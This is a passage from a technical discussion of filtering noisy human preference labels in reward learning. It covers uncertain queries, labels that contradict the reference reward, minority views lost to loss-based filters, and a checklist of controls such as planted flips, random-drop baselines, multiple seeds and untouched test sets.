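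The benefit of uncertain queries depends on the setting. In the control experiments of *LEMUR* (2026), they gave only a modest gain over random queries at the same budget. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared the two on three ordinary classification datasets, with 100 paired runs per comparison. With clean labels, querying uncertain examples raised accuracy, averaged over the whole budget, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On one dataset, but not the other two, errors concentrated on difficult examples reduced this advantage more than random errors did, by about a point at six of eight noise rates. Uncertain queries never did worse on average than random ones, even at 30 per cent noise.

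Uy did not filter the labels afterwards, and a filter could turn a small advantage into a loss by discarding the labels the queries were meant to collect. The simplest protection is to let labellers skip a pair or call a tie. Another is to model the labeller's limits. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) choose queries on the assumption that answers are unreliable when two items are nearly identical or too different to compare meaningfully.

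### When most labels contradict the reference

Selection assumes that correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 labels contradict the reference judgement and follow a consistent pattern. A model trained on all 100 learns the majority's ranking, so those 60 labels have the smallest losses. A filter that keeps the 60 labels with the smallest losses would then keep all the wrong ones and discard all 40 correct ones.

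Comparing two ordinary labellers cannot show whether most of their labels are wrong. If each errs independently on 60 per cent of pairs, they disagree on 48 per cent, the same as if each erred on 40 per cent. Only an outside reference can distinguish the two cases, and it may also contain errors.

In the two human-labelled datasets for a pen task on Adroit, a simulated robot hand, 60 and 55 per cent of the labels contradicted the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* treats these contradictory labels as noise and argues that they limited performance. In support, it shows that every preference method tested on a four-legged robot got worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50 per cent.

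Yet policies trained on the Adroit labels did well. The paper's proposed method scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, and an older method, DPPO, scored 76 and 75. If the labels had been mostly wrong about the task, the scores would probably have been much lower. Perhaps the labelers judged the pen handling correctly, and the reward summed over a short clip was a poor measure of it.

These scores are inconclusive because a policy can do well on such data without useful labels. Mu and colleagues avoided D4RL, the benchmark collection that includes these pen datasets, because agents trained on it can perform well even with wrong rewards. The method that scored 70 and 89 was also trained partly to imitate the recorded behaviour in the pen task. However, high scores were not guaranteed. A third method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4, which the paper attributes to its need for repeated clips.

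A direct test would train the same method on the original labels, on reversed labels and on random labels. Similar scores for all three would mean that the policy was mostly imitating the data. If the original labels did clearly better than the reversed ones, the labelers had probably understood the task and the clip-level reward was the wrong reference. If the reversed labels did better, the labelers had misjudged the task. Reversing the labels or filtering them against the reward would be premature before this test is run.

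### Disagreement that is not error

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer short answers to a certain kind of question, 30 per cent prefer detailed ones, and everyone labels honestly. A well-trained reward model gives the short answer a 70 per cent probability, so a label for it has a loss of 0.36 and a label for the detailed answer has a loss of 1.20. A filter that removes labels with a loss above 0.69 therefore removes all the minority labels, 30 in every 100. The remaining labels all favour the short answer, and further training on them pushes the predicted probability towards 100 per cent.

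A filter can raise the clean label ratio from 70 to 100 per cent, measured against the majority's choice, and still make the model worse at predicting new labels. If the model trained on the filtered labels predicts the majority's choice with 99 per cent probability, its average loss on new labels from the same population is 1.39. The loss is 0.61 for a model that predicts 70 per cent and 0.69 for one that predicts 50 per cent.

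The exaggeration carries over to the language model. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty strength β is 1, the best policy gives the short answer 70 per cent of the time under the first reward model and 99 per cent of the time under the second.

Real data contain both disagreement and mistakes. If each person in the example mislabels 10 per cent of the time, 34 of every 100 labels favour the detailed answer. Of these, 27 are correct and 7 are mistakes. The filter removes all 34, so it discards nearly four correct labels for every mistake it removes. It also keeps three mistakes by people who prefer the detailed answer.

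Studies of annotator disagreement give some evidence that this matters in practice. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs (2025)* compared five ways of handling conflicting ratings when training a language model to be less toxic.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
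| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Pick one at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only items with full consensus | 0.039 |

Full consensus, the method closest to filtering by agreement, did worst by far. Part of the reason may be that it leaves fewer examples to train on. Majority vote did barely better than picking one rating at random.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values (2026)* found that models were overconfident when annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. It suggests that reward models may have the same problem, but stresses that its evidence covers only this distinction in one dataset. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck (2025)* cites a related finding from preference training, in which language models trained on pooled labels were rewarded as much for decisive choices when people disagreed as when they agreed. It recommends publishing each annotator's labels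 separately.

Defenders of filtering can reply that a split vote does not prove that a minority view exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some people have no settled preference, make one up when asked, or respond to the way the question is posed. Keeping their labels does not protect anyone's values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* also concedes that, with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post.

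Asking the same people again can help separate the two. In the example above, suppose the 34 people who favoured the detailed answer judge the pair a second time, and again slip 10 per cent of the time. About 25 would repeat their answer, and 24 of those would sincerely hold that view. The check uses 34 queries, so on a small budget it makes sense only for groups of pairs that the filter rejects unusually often. It also requires a record of who gave each label, and enough delay that people do not just remember their answer.

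If the minority view is stable, a program can model it instead of removing it. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains several reward networks on conflicting robot labels and blends their outputs differently for each clip. The networks can then learn different patterns of preference, but somebody still has to decide whose preferences the final policy should follow.

### A test routine

The following checks can reveal most of these failures before anyone relies on a filter.

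| Check | Sign of trouble | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse some labels on purpose | The filter removes planted flips at about the same rate as other labels | The score does not detect errors |
| Measure the clean label ratio by subgroup | The ratio rises overall but falls in one group | The model has learned that group's errors |
| Drop the same number of labels at random | Random dropping works as well as the filter | Any gain over the full dataset comes from its smaller size |
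| Train without a filter | The unfiltered model does better | The filter loses more useful information than it saves |
| Repeat with several random seeds | The order of the methods changes, or one run collapses | The apparent gain may be luck |
| Score on an untouched trusted test set | Training loss falls but test accuracy does not rise | The selector is confirming its own mistakes |

In a fixed dataset, a user can test the filter without collecting extra labels by deliberately reversing some of the existing ones. Suppose a user reverses 50 of 500 labels in a copy of the data, and the filter removes a quarter of the labels. A filter that removed labels at random would catch about 12 or 13 of the planted flips. If the original noise rate was 20 per cent, a perfect filter could catch at most about 40, because reversing a label that was already wrong makes it right. Randomly chosen flips test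 only for random errors, so a second trial should reverse labels on close pairs, similar clips or any other kind of pair the audit found suspicious. In online learning, a planted flip changes what the agent does next, so this test should be run in a simulator.

The subgroup check matters because filtering can lower the overall noise rate while raising it in one group. Suppose 400 clear pairs contain 40 wrong labels and 100 close pairs contain 60. The filter keeps 350 clear pairs, 5 of them mislabelled, and 60 close pairs, 50 of them mislabelled. The overall noise rate falls from 20 to 13 per cent, but the rate among close pairs rises from 60 to 83 per cent. Pairs can usefully be grouped by score gap, item similarity, answer length, annotator and, in online learning, batch age. An audit of 100 random pairs would contain only about 20 close ones, so a suspicious group needs its own sample.

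The random-drop control should use the same training settings as the filtered run, including the number of updates. In a simulation, where the errors are known, another control can test whether the remaining errors are unusually harmful. Uy gave a comparison run random errors at the query method's average error rate. Uy found no reliable sign that errors on difficult examples did extra harm, and in two of 24 comparisons they did significantly less harm than random ones. For a filter, the equivalent control is a dataset of the same size and noise rate with its errors placed at random. If the filtered set produces a worse model than this control, the cause could be the errors it kept or the useful pairs it lost.

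Five seeds are often too few to compare methods in simulated control. Many of the returns in Li and colleagues' study have a standard deviation of roughly 150. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is then about 95, so a true difference of 100 would be easy to miss. Reducing the standard error to 50 takes 18 runs per method. Fewer runs can be enough if both methods use the same starting weights and the same label errors, because some of the variation then cancels out.

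Results with language models can vary just as much between seeds. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random choice of pairs for online DPO. Active choice brought almost no gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per update. With one small model, Gemma-2B, random choice lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. A test with a single seed could therefore have made random choice look either harmless or disastrous. Active choice left the model's accuracy nearly unchanged.

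Repeating an online experiment with human labellers is expensive. Comparing a filter, random dropping and no filter over five seeds, with 500 labels per run, takes 7,500 queries. A small project would do better to run the full comparison with a scripted labeller that makes some patterned errors, and save its human queries for the audit and the test set.

The trusted test set should be a random sample drawn before any filtering, and nobody should use it to set the cutoff. If the filter has also cleaned the test set, the difficult pairs are missing and the measured accuracy is too high. Some test pairs should have separately recorded judgements from several people, to check the model's confidence. If people agree with the model on only 70 per cent of the pairs where it predicts 90 per cent, it is overconfident, and the filter may have removed a real minority view.

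Selection can improve one measure of quality while worsening another, so evaluation needs more than one. On one of Uy's datasets, querying uncertain examples raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, which measures how well a model ranks examples, by 2.2 points. Oh and colleagues saw win rates above 90 per cent from a weak reward model while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. They had used the same reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results, so test-set evaluation should use a judge that was not involved in training or filtering.
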